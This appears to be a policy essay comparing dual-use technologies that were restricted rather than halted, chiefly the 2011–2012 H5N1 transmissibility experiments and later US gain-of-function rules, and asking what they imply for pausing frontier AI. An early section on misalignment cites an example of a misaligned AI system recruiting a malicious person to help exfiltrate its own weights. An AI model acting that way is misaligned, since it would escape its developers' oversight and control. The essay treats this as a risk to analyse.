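# Dual-Use Technologies Restricted Rather Than Halted: Historical Cases and What They Suggest for AI

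## Restricting a technology and halting it: the terms and the argument from precedent

A dual-use technology is knowledge, material or equipment that can be used for both good and harm. Enriched uranium fuels power stations, and if enriched further it can be used in bombs. Encryption protects a bank's customers and also hides criminals' messages. Since 1945 scientists and governments have looked for ways to keep the benefits of such technologies without making weapons available to anyone who wants them. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want developers to pause work on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. One reason they give is that terrorists, criminals or hostile states could use these models to cause mass harm.

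When people fear that a technology will be misused, they disagree about whether its development must stop or whether an authority can control the dangerous part while the rest goes on. Those who think control is enough tend to point to precedents. Virologists kept working on H5N1 bird flu after an outcry over experiments that made the virus spread more easily. Programmers kept writing encryption software in the 1990s while the US government restricted its export, and utilities built nuclear power stations under international inspection. In 2026 the US restricted the export of two AI models, which added a case from AI itself. How much these precedents prove depends partly on the meaning of some words that people use loosely.

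### What makes a technology dual-use

Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, compares two kinds of official definition. The European Commission's covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, was concerned with technologies that people can use legitimately for human betterment and misuse for bioterrorism. Unlike the European definition, which classifies the item itself, the American one focuses on what somebody does with it.

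Whether a purpose is civil or military is a poor guide to whether it is good or harmful. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, imagine a drug supplier who releases a pathogen to sell the cure, which is a civil but wicked purpose. An army that studies how a pathogen travels through the air, purely to protect people against an enemy's weapon, has a military purpose that many would defend.

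In the loose sense, almost everything is dual-use, including kitchen knives. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, narrows the term to cases that meet three conditions: someone is considering a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge; people could use that knowledge well or badly; and the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether the project is permissible, a condition kitchen knives do not meet.

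An Australian experiment from 2001, which Miller and Selgelid retell, meets all three. Mice periodically overrun parts of Australia, and scientists wanted an infectious contraceptive to control them. They spliced the gene for interleukin-4, a molecule that helps regulate immune reactions, into a mild mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox or vaccinated against it. The same change might let smallpox, a related virus that infects humans, get past the human vaccine. Any harm would come from somebody else who read the scientists' paper.

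### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to do harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when an altered virus escapes from a laboratory. AI brings a further danger that researchers call misalignment, in which the system itself acts against its developers' intentions.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sort these dangers by adversary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, while mistakes have no adversary. They separate the categories because the remedies differ. A developer counters misuse by keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, and counters misalignment by training and supervising the system better and by limiting what it can reach. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, does much to prevent mistakes. The categories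 can overlap. In one of their examples, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its trained parameters.

The historical precedents bear mainly on misuse, though the bird flu experiments also raised fears of accident. A reactor or an encryption program has no aims of its own, so a good record of inspecting reactors is little evidence about AI systems that might have aims. This limits the argument from precedent a good deal, because one of the main cases for slowing AI rests on misalignment. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an employee of the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety research is slow, and that developers who lack the time to make each new generation of AI safe may build one that destroys humanity. A reader could accept everything the precedents suggest about misuse and still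 want a pause for that reason.

Progress on misalignment does not automatically reduce the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

### Halts and targeted controls

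A halt stops the development of a technology or a line of research, whether through a law, a loss of funding or an agreement. A moratorium is a halt intended to be temporary, which researchers may adopt voluntarily or a government may impose. A targeted control restricts one part of a technology (a material, an export, an experiment, a class of user) and leaves the rest free to develop.

Whether a measure counts as a restriction or a halt can depend on how broadly the technology is defined. In 2012 influenza researchers suspended experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, which halted that line of research but was only a narrow restriction on influenza science as a whole. A ban on training AI models above some level of capability would likewise halt frontier AI while leaving most other uses of AI alone, so supporters could accurately call it targeted and opponents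 could accurately call it a halt. It is therefore useful to specify exactly what stops. Bostrom draws a similar distinction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He thinks a general stop to technological development is unrealistic and would be ruinous if it succeeded, but that it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous directions.

Between doing nothing and a ban lies a range of measures, which run roughly from mild to strict:

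- Publication review. An editor or official weighs whether a paper would do more harm than good. In 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals declared that on occasion a paper should be changed or left unpublished for this reason.
- Export licence. A seller needs government permission before sending listed goods, software or technical information to foreigners. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates such lists, control exports of equipment related to computer intrusion software.
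- Inspection. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit civil nuclear sites to check that states are not using them for weapons.
- Staged access. A developer opens a technology to some users before others, or only to some. Shah and colleagues propose restricting AI models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and purposes.
- Funding bar. A funder refuses to pay. Under a US policy of March 2012, as the journal DomPrep reported, federal agencies could withhold or end a grant when a researcher's plan for reducing the risk was inadequate.
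- Moratorium. The influenza researchers' suspension of 2012 is the example that recurs most in this debate.
- Prohibition. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 undertake never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that lack a peaceful justification.

The order is approximate. A funding ban stops work that depends on public money but may not affect a private company. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright but allows scientists to grow the same microbes for vaccines, so medical research continued under it.

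A strict rule can also protect less than a mild one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, but its inspectors report to a board of governors, which can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council. The convention bans biological weapons but has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed them until defectors exposed the programme.

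The measures also differ in where the burden of proof falls. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2018) records that the bioethicist Alta Charo described a spectrum of policies at a workshop. At the "promotional" end, officials assume that a technology is safe until a specific sign of danger appears. At the "preventive" end, they assume it is dangerous until someone proves it safe, and in between they judge case by case. Much of the dispute over pausing AI is about which assumption to start from. Opponents of a pause often say that governments do not halt most new technologies, so whoever wants a halt must show that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

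### Chokepoints

A targeted control needs a chokepoint, which is a step that misuse requires and that an authority can watch or block.

In the mousepox case, the chokepoint was access to the smallpox virus. Withholding the splicing technique would have achieved little, because standard textbooks described it and it needed no extraordinary equipment. But anyone who wanted to try it on smallpox would have needed the virus, which officially exists in only two secure facilities. Miller and Selgelid recognized as early as 2007 that this barrier might not last, because laboratories had learned to build viruses from scratch and a would-be terrorist might in time buy a machine to do it. Harris's chapter on biology in the American Academy of Arts & Sciences volume describes a similar erosion of equipment controls. Older controls covered items such as fermenters and high-containment facilities, which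 relatively few countries could supply, whereas gene synthesis machines are now widely available.

Policy can sometimes create a chokepoint where technology has removed one. Miller and Selgelid suggest requiring gene-synthesis companies to report orders for the genomes of dangerous organisms. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not own synthesis machines.

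Nuclear weapons are a favourable case for restriction because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to make, and work with nuclear material leaves detectable traces. Bostrom imagines a world where a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery, and where secrecy and confiscation fail and cities burn. Computer attacks are far less deadly but closer to this scenario. Harris judges that the lack of choke points makes it "nearly impossible" to govern the development of cyber weapons.

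A table in Harris's conclusion gives some idea of the difference. It lists 27 kinds of governance measure, from treaties to codes of ethics, and gives examples of 25 of them for biology, 22 for nuclear technology and five for information technology. These counts don't measure how strong the controls are. Biology has the most, but the table gives no example for biology of international oversight of what states do with their materials, which IAEA inspections provide for nuclear energy.

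### The argument in steps

The reasoning from these precedents to AI runs as follows:

1. Earlier technologies carried a grave risk of misuse.
2. Authorities met that risk with targeted controls instead of a halt.
3. The outcome was acceptable.
4. Frontier AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter.
5. So the risk of misuse, taken alone, does not justify pausing frontier AI.

Steps 1 and 2 are matters of record, so we can check them directly against the cases. But the reason officials chose not to halt a technology matters as much as the choice itself. If they judged that controls would suffice, the case supports the argument. If they lacked the power to impose a halt, or a halt would have cost some industry too much, the case is evidence of what was politically possible and much weaker evidence of what was safe. The cases may also be a biased sample, since people remember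 these technologies as precedents partly because nobody halted them.

Step 3, the claim that the outcome was acceptable, is only partly testable, because misuse may have stayed rare for reasons unconnected with the controls. Harris credits deterrence, defence and reprisal with a major role in preventing the use of nuclear weapons, so inspections cannot be the whole explanation. Rosner, in the *Preface* to the same volume, calls it remarkable that so few states have seriously violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but concedes that sanctions failed to stop North Korea. Bostrom argues that luck, rather than careful policy, explains why humanity has not yet invented anything that destroys civilisation by default.

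If the controls on a technology left a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse every year, the chance of getting through fifty years without a catastrophe would be about 60% (0.99^50). Fifty years without one could therefore be luck, and would be more likely than not even at a level of risk that hardly anyone would knowingly accept. Frequent, smaller misuse is easier to learn from, because there are enough cases to show whether a control made a difference.

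The historical cases can show which features made control workable, but they cannot settle step 4, the resemblance between AI and the earlier technologies, because that depends on whether AI has those features. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) says that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if dangerous AI takes substantial resources to build and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI is easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering are a better model, and Vermeer advises caution about copying the rules for encryption. The answer may also change over time. Rosner observes that rare capabilities become ordinary and can no longer be regulated, and gives computing as an example. Advocates of stopping AI read the precedents differently. *Toward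 a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models for an AI "pause button".

The conclusion in step 5 also depends on the seldom-stated assumption that adequate controls will be ready by the time the danger arrives. Reactor controls took decades to build, so they are a reassuring precedent only if there is similar time to build controls for AI.

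People often confuse the argument from precedent with the argument that a pause cannot work, whether or not it is needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the second view in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, arguing that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. That claim could be true or false regardless of how well historical controls worked.

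### Five questions for each case

The cases differ too much for a general verdict of "it worked" or "it failed" to be of much use. Asking the same five questions of each case makes them comparable.

1. What did people fear, and from whom? Deterrence can work on a government that expects retaliation. It works badly on a small group that nobody can identify after an attack, and Harris counts this difficulty of attribution among the main problems in both biology and computing.
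2. What exactly did the authority restrict? "Restrictions on encryption", for instance, might mean limits on writing it, using it or selling it abroad, and these are very different things.
3. Was there a chokepoint, and did it last?
4. Who wanted the work to continue, and what would a halt have cost them? Organised interests shape the controls too. Harris records that US biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies opposed on-site inspections during the failed attempt to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.
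5. Did misuse fall, and at what price? The price includes work that never happens. Scientists told Miller and Selgelid's generation of policymakers that a vague category of "sensitive" research would scare people away from important subjects, and a control can do that damage without stopping a single attacker.

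## The H5N1 bird flu experiments and the moratorium of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that kills poultry in large numbers and occasionally infects people, usually after contact with sick birds. Doctors first identified it in humans in Asia in 1997. About 60% of people known to have caught it by 2012 had died. Enemark (2017) notes in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that this figure covers only confirmed cases and that the true death rate is probably much lower. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Health officials worried that this might change, and in 2011 two laboratories showed that the virus could become able to spread between ferrets.

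### What the two groups set out to learn

Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. Some highly respected virologists had thought that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier was not convinced, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records that he decided to try to make a virus that did. He argued that if such a change was possible, surveillance teams could look for signs of it in birds and stop an outbreak before it became a pandemic.

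Influenza researchers cannot run such experiments on people, so they use ferrets, whose respiratory systems closely resemble those of humans. They generally assume that a flu virus that passes between ferrets can pass between humans. Both groups produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, and found that relatively few genetic changes were enough.

Experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) to read the papers called them proof-of-principle studies, in a report reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The studies showed that the altered viruses could spread between mammals. Neither group had designed its work to measure how easily they spread or how severe the disease was, and the results gave no estimate of how likely the same changes were in nature. Virologists also disagreed about whether the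 viruses would behave in people as they did in ferrets.

### The request to withhold details, and the pause

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he called part of the finding "very bad news" and one of his own experiments "really, really stupid". The press and counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic took him at his word.

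By then Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts with no legal power over journals, to review both. The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced that the government had passed this recommendation on to the authors and editors.

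Board members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 they had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people, and cleared them for publication. This time they judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and feared that the details would help some person, organisation or government build a similar virus. Their chairman, Paul Keim, told Scientific American that the worst cases were "just enormous" (*Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*).

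On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause some of their work for 60 days. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause covered research that would produce H5N1 viruses able to spread more easily among mammals, and live experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue, including surveillance of the virus in birds and people, and work on vaccines and drugs that did not use the altered viruses. The NIH and other US agencies that ran or paid for such experiments said they would observe the pause too.

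The board mainly feared the spread of information that already existed, and in January 2012 its members suggested a moratorium on communicating such results. The researchers' pause only stopped the production of new results, so it did not directly address this worry. For the two finished papers, it mostly gave people time to argue about what to do with them. Board members compared the moment to the pause that biologists had called in 1974 on splicing DNA from different organisms.

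### Why redaction failed

Publishing the findings without the details needed to replicate the experiments at first looked like an obvious compromise. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the editors of *Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider it if someone found a way to get the full details to the influenza researchers and health officials who needed them. The US government began working on a way to do so.

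The WHO held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, where the 22 participants read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, so redaction was not a viable option for these two papers. Somebody would have to decide who had a legitimate need for the details, and under what law. The system would also have to get the details to laboratories in many countries, including those where H5N1 was circulating in poultry, and keep them secret there. Some participants added that redaction would hide little, because the groups had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

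That last point is weaker than it looks, because the board was worried about less knowledgeable people as well as expert scientists. One member, David Franz, spoke of keeping the information from "amateurs", and a redacted paper might well have slowed them down.

Redaction also created a diplomatic problem. This research depends on virus samples from countries with outbreaks. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, the WHO's member states had agreed that such countries would share samples and receive some of the benefits. If the United States then withheld results that might help the same countries protect themselves, they could reasonably ask why they should keep sending samples.

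When the board met again in March, officials said they were still looking for a secure way to share the details. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, wrote in late April that this work was continuing. But according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), the discussions since December had led to the conclusion that nobody could build such a system quickly, if at all. Enemark has since proposed a narrower version, in which a government would license the author to send the complete paper to a list of named recipients. This settles who controls access but does less to protect secrecy, since any recipient could forward the file.

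### The board reverses itself

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

Since December, the authors had clarified their results, and it had emerged that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also received new field data on how H5N1 was evolving and a classified security briefing. The majority concluded that the papers would not let anyone do harm in the near term and that the information could help surveillance. They still thought the research raised dual-use concerns, and said they would need to reconsider if the authors added anything that would help someone build a virus both highly deadly and easily spread.

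The six dissenters read the same manuscript and thought it "immediately and directly" enabled misuse. They found Kawaoka's manuscript less worrying because his group had worked with less virulent viruses. The NSABB later wrote that the split showed how much such assessments depend on informed but subjective judgment.

One dissenter, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, argued in a leaked letter that NIH officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result it did. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's research centre publishes, covered the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm wrote that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work were in the same line of research and had an interest in the outcome, and that the security briefing was close to useless. He thought the board had only "kicked the can down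 the road" to the next manuscript. Patterson replied that the agenda was not designed to produce any outcome, that Osterholm had not commented on the draft when he had the chance, and that other members had found the briefing thorough. This exchange does not settle whether the meeting was slanted, but the NIH had paid for the experiments and was organising the review of whether to publish them, which would have invited suspicion however fairly it behaved.

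NIH director Francis Collins and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

Meanwhile, the US government had moved the decision to an earlier stage. On 29 March, the day the board began its second review, it issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that others could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded for work that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and was likely to have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If a project met the definition, the agency and the researcher had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify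 the work or refuse to fund it. Epstein points out that the policy would have caught the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage, but he calls it too shallow for them because it applied the same standard to research that might start a pandemic as to research with much smaller risks.

### A weapons law applied to a manuscript

Fouchier was still not free to publish after American approval, because the Dutch government had its own doubts. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper outright but had no law that let them do so, though they did have export controls.

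A 2009 European Union regulation requires a government licence to export listed dual-use items from the EU, in order to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The list includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, and the controls also cover technical information about listed items sent by any electronic means. On that reading, Fouchier would have been exporting weapons-related technology when he emailed his manuscript to a journal in the United States. According to Enemark, no European government had previously required a permit for submitting a paper.

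The Dutch government explained its position in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to parliament of 7 March. The ministers noted that the WHO meeting had included no experts on security or weapons proliferation, and they wanted somebody to weigh those risks against the health benefits. They had already issued one licence, under strict conditions, so that Fouchier's group could show its results to the small group in Geneva.

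Fouchier argued that his work was basic science, which the regulation exempts. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", he said in April, as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty for exporting without a permit was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012) reported that he applied under protest on 24 April, still calling the demand censorship. The government granted the permit three days later.

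Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to stop the demand from becoming a precedent. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal and so went beyond basic research, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. It also rejected the argument by Fouchier's lawyer that the methods were already in the public domain. The court said the study went beyond known methods, and it took *Science*'s willingness to publish as a sign that the findings were new. By that reasoning, the public-domain exemption would rarely apply to a paper on a listed pathogen, since journals seldom publish findings that are already known.

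In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one, so he had no basis for a complaint. The judges did not decide whether his work was basic research. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, told Arms Control Law that the common opinion was that the old rule still applied, and that a researcher who objected should sue before applying for a licence.

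The law fitted the problem badly. It covered only listed pathogens, and the list left out H7N9, another bird flu, which had killed 43 people in China in 2013. Fouchier told CIDRAP News, in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), that the ruling would not affect his plans to study H7N9, but that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits across the EU. Officials could also only grant or refuse a licence to publish, so the law offered no option between publishing a paper in full and suppressing it.

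In a second letter, dated September 2012, the Dutch ministers admitted to larger gaps. The state had no complete list of the places that held dangerous pathogens, and almost no legal requirements for guarding those pathogens against deliberate misuse. It also had no policy that covered dual-use research from the grant application to the published paper. The export licence had become the main safeguard because there were so few others.

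### The argument over benefit and misuse

H5N1 was already circulating and mutating in birds, so the researchers argued that the dangerous version might appear whether or not anyone studied it. GBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) quotes Kawaoka as saying that nature already posed the risk and that "not doing the research is really putting us in danger".

He argued that nature may produce such a virus, and that knowing how a laboratory produced one will help people cope when it happens. Few critics denied the first claim, but they strongly disputed the second. Keim doubted that surveillance was good enough to spot an emerging virus in time to stop it, or that vaccines and drugs would be adequate even if it was. The dissenters on the board added that viruses in the wild might change in different ways from the laboratory ones, so watching for the laboratory's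 changes could distract surveillance teams from the changes that mattered. Osterholm reported that experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the data would not fundamentally change practice in the affected countries without major new resources.

Fouchier answered that even a failed attempt to contain an outbreak would leave the world better off. Scientists could test vaccines and antiviral drugs against the altered viruses in advance and gain months when a pandemic came. The board's majority also thought the new field data strengthened the case for surveillance. The benefit looks real but modest, because much of it depended on health systems that could act on a warning.

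Fouchier said that terrorists had much easier ways to do harm and that other scientists had already published the methods. Enemark thinks the second point overlooks how a paper gathers, organises and explains scattered information, which reduces the time and skill a would-be attacker needs. But he also sees reason to worry less, because Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on weapons programmes found that success depends heavily on management and organisation, which a published article does not transfer.

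No one could quantify any of this. Enemark concludes that the Dutch decision must have rested on the subjective assessments of experts with different backgrounds and values, and the same was plainly true in Washington.

### From misuse to laboratory accident

Osterholm thought the research should be done and said he had faith in Fouchier and Kawaoka, but he feared that publication would lead other people to copy them. He worried about terrorists, and also about well-meaning copyists who might cause great harm by accident, such as vaccine companies with imperfect safety measures and universities without modern facilities. "All we have to do is be wrong once," he told CIDRAP News in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013).

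The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated, as Enemark reports it, that the likelihood of a scientist somewhere being accidentally infected approached 20% over ten years, or a little over 2% a year. An infection would lead to a pandemic only if the infected person passed the virus on and the outbreak escaped control. If, purely for illustration, one infection in twenty led to a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic over the decade would be about 1%, and it could kill millions. Nobody knew the real fraction, and the ferret studies could not determine it.

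Fouchier replied that scientific research had never triggered a virus pandemic. Enemark responds that laboratory infections, including with the SARS virus, have gone undetected before. The lack of a past pandemic from research is also weak evidence about a kind of virus that laboratories had only just started to make.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected to the process more than to any particular number. He called the end of the pause "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits, and researchers and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings. *Nature*, which had published Kawaoka's paper, agreed in an editorial that there was still no independent analysis, and pointed out that the nuclear power industry routinely did formal risk assessments.

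Accidents elsewhere strengthened the critics' case. In 2014 US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these incidents involved viruses that scientists had made more transmissible, but they happened at the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Epstein says safety procedures should have been at their best. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, then called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the risks. Another, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such work was essential and that laboratories could do it safely.

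As concern shifted toward laboratory leaks, different controls made sense. Withholding a paper may stop a terrorist or a careless imitator, but it does nothing to prevent a leak from the original laboratory. That requires laboratory containment, which has no effect on what a stranger does with a published paper. Export control, like withholding a paper, limits who gets the research, and by 2015 van der Bruggen's interviewer was asking whether fears about laboratory safety could justify it at all.

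### The end of the pause, and the longer wait for US money

The 60-day pause lasted just over a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared in *Science* and *Nature* that it had met its aims in some countries and was close to meeting them in others. They wrote that researchers whose governments and institutions had approved the work had a "public-health responsibility" to resume it. They ended the letter by arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks because such a virus might emerge in nature. The natural risk is a reason to think the work has some benefit, but it does not by itself show that the benefit is larger than the danger the work adds.

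Researchers could restart only where governments had settled their rules. The Netherlands was ready, and the scientists said China was too. Canada allowed the experiments in laboratories at the highest level of containment. Japan and the United States were still reviewing their policies, and the American delay also affected work abroad because the NIH funded so much of the research. Kawaoka could not restart, and Fouchier could resume only the work that the NIH did not fund. Fouchier said the group had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long its review would take.

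The US health department published its conditions on 21 February 2013. A proposal to make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air could receive money only if it met all seven:

1. Natural evolution could produce the virus.
2. The research addresses a question of high significance for public health.
3. No safer method could answer that question.
4. The laboratory can manage the safety risks to its workers and the public.
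5. It can also manage the security risks.
6. The researchers expect to share the results widely.
7. The form of funding allows the government to oversee the work and how the researchers communicate it.

Officials above the funding agency had to review each proposal and could veto it, but their approval did not oblige the agency to fund it. Epstein considers the first condition the most important. If a virus would never arise naturally, it could cause a pandemic only by escaping from the project that made it, so the research would protect people against a threat it had created.

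In December 2011 the government had asked journals to publish less of the research. Under the sixth condition, it would not fund experiments of this kind unless it expected the results to be suitable for wide circulation. The rule did not cover laboratories that took no US money. In October 2014 the government went further and paused its funding for a wider class of experiments, on other viruses as well as influenza.

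### The five questions applied to H5N1

People at first feared a terrorist, a rogue scientist or a hostile state, and later a careless laboratory. Threats of retaliation would not deter an accident, but inspectors can find a badly run laboratory much more easily than a terrorist.

The authorities restricted much less than the word "moratorium" suggests. The request for redaction delayed the two papers and then lapsed. The pause stopped one family of experiments, and the scientists imposed it on themselves. The conditions on US grants were the lasting restriction.

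*Was there a chokepoint, and did it last?* Information was a poor chokepoint. Once two groups had results and one had described its findings at a conference, no authority had a workable way to give some readers access and deny it to the rest. Funding worked better because a single agency supported both laboratories, but it will keep working only while most people who want to do such experiments need that agency's money.

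The virologists, the NIH and the WHO wanted the H5N1 experiments to continue. No large industry depended on the experiments. A permanent halt would have ended a line of research at a few laboratories and deprived the public of an uncertain amount of protection against a pandemic. These losses would have been small compared with those from halting a technology on which whole economies rely, but the governments involved still did not choose a permanent halt.

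Nobody is known to have used either H5N1 paper to cause harm. The controls explain little of that, since both papers have been public in full since 2012. That record is some evidence that the misuse the board feared was harder, or less attractive, than it seemed in 2011, but an attack of this kind would be so rare that years without one prove little. The controls delayed the papers by some months and the experiments by about a year, or longer for those that relied on US money. The case is a mixed precedent for restricting research instead of halting it. Most of the board came to believe that publishing was safe enough, but they decided when nobody had managed to build the targeted control they had first asked for.

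## US rules on gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2026

In February 2013 the US government set conditions for funding risky H5N1 experiments, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, but these lasted twenty months. Between 2014 and 2026 the government paused funding for such work, restored it under a different review, planned a wider review, suspended the funding again and finally prohibited it.

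Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger property, such as easier spread. Much of it is routine, such as exposing bacteria to an antibiotic to study how they become resistant. Officials therefore had to define which experiments were dangerous each time they wrote a rule, and most disputes since 2014 have been about those definitions.

### The pause of 2014 and the review of 2017

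In October 2014, a few months after the accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such work, from any source, to stop voluntarily. Most work on naturally occurring viruses could continue, and agency heads could exempt projects that were urgent for public health or national security. The pause affected about twenty NIH projects, and the agency later let roughly half of them continue.

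The health department replaced the pause with review rules in December 2017. The rules applied to any pathogen likely to be both highly contagious and highly lethal, not just the three kinds of virus covered by the pause. An agency such as the NIH identified proposals it wanted to fund that it expected to create such a pathogen, and sent them to a panel at the department, which weighed the risks against the benefits. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group's scientific panel, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the principles were reasonable but the department could strengthen the process.

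In its first few years the panel reviewed only three projects. Scientists may have proposed very few experiments of this kind, or the NIH may have referred too few of those it received. Outsiders could hardly tell which, because officials published little about their decisions. By 2022 critics were asking for more openness, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The rules also did not cover some experiments without federal funding. Boston University said these included one of its own studies, which had caused a public controversy in October 2022.

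### The pandemic and the policy of 2024

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had reviewed the H5N1 papers, began discussing reforms in January 2020, paused to work on the pandemic, and issued proposals three years later. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times that COVID-19 had strengthened the critics' case for overseeing a broader set of viruses. The virus caused a global disaster while killing only a tiny fraction of the people it infected, so a rule limited to highly lethal pathogens would not have covered it.

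In May 2024 the White House published a stricter policy. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) attributed the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan, China, in which scientists had manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. More experiments would need special review, though the rules were narrower than those proposed in 2023. Attempts to recreate extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny.

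The policy banned little outright. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) reports that, as the NIH applied it, the policy barred federal funding for covered work in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. Elsewhere, an experiment could go ahead if it passed review.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had helped estimate the odds of a laboratory infection and had long pressed for tighter rules, gave the new policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

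The 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, which displaced the policy, so nobody learned how well it would have worked.

### The suspensions of 2025

The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and suspended it everywhere else until officials had written a new policy. They had 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, so the policy was due in early September 2025. They took more than fourteen months, and the suspension lasted all that time.

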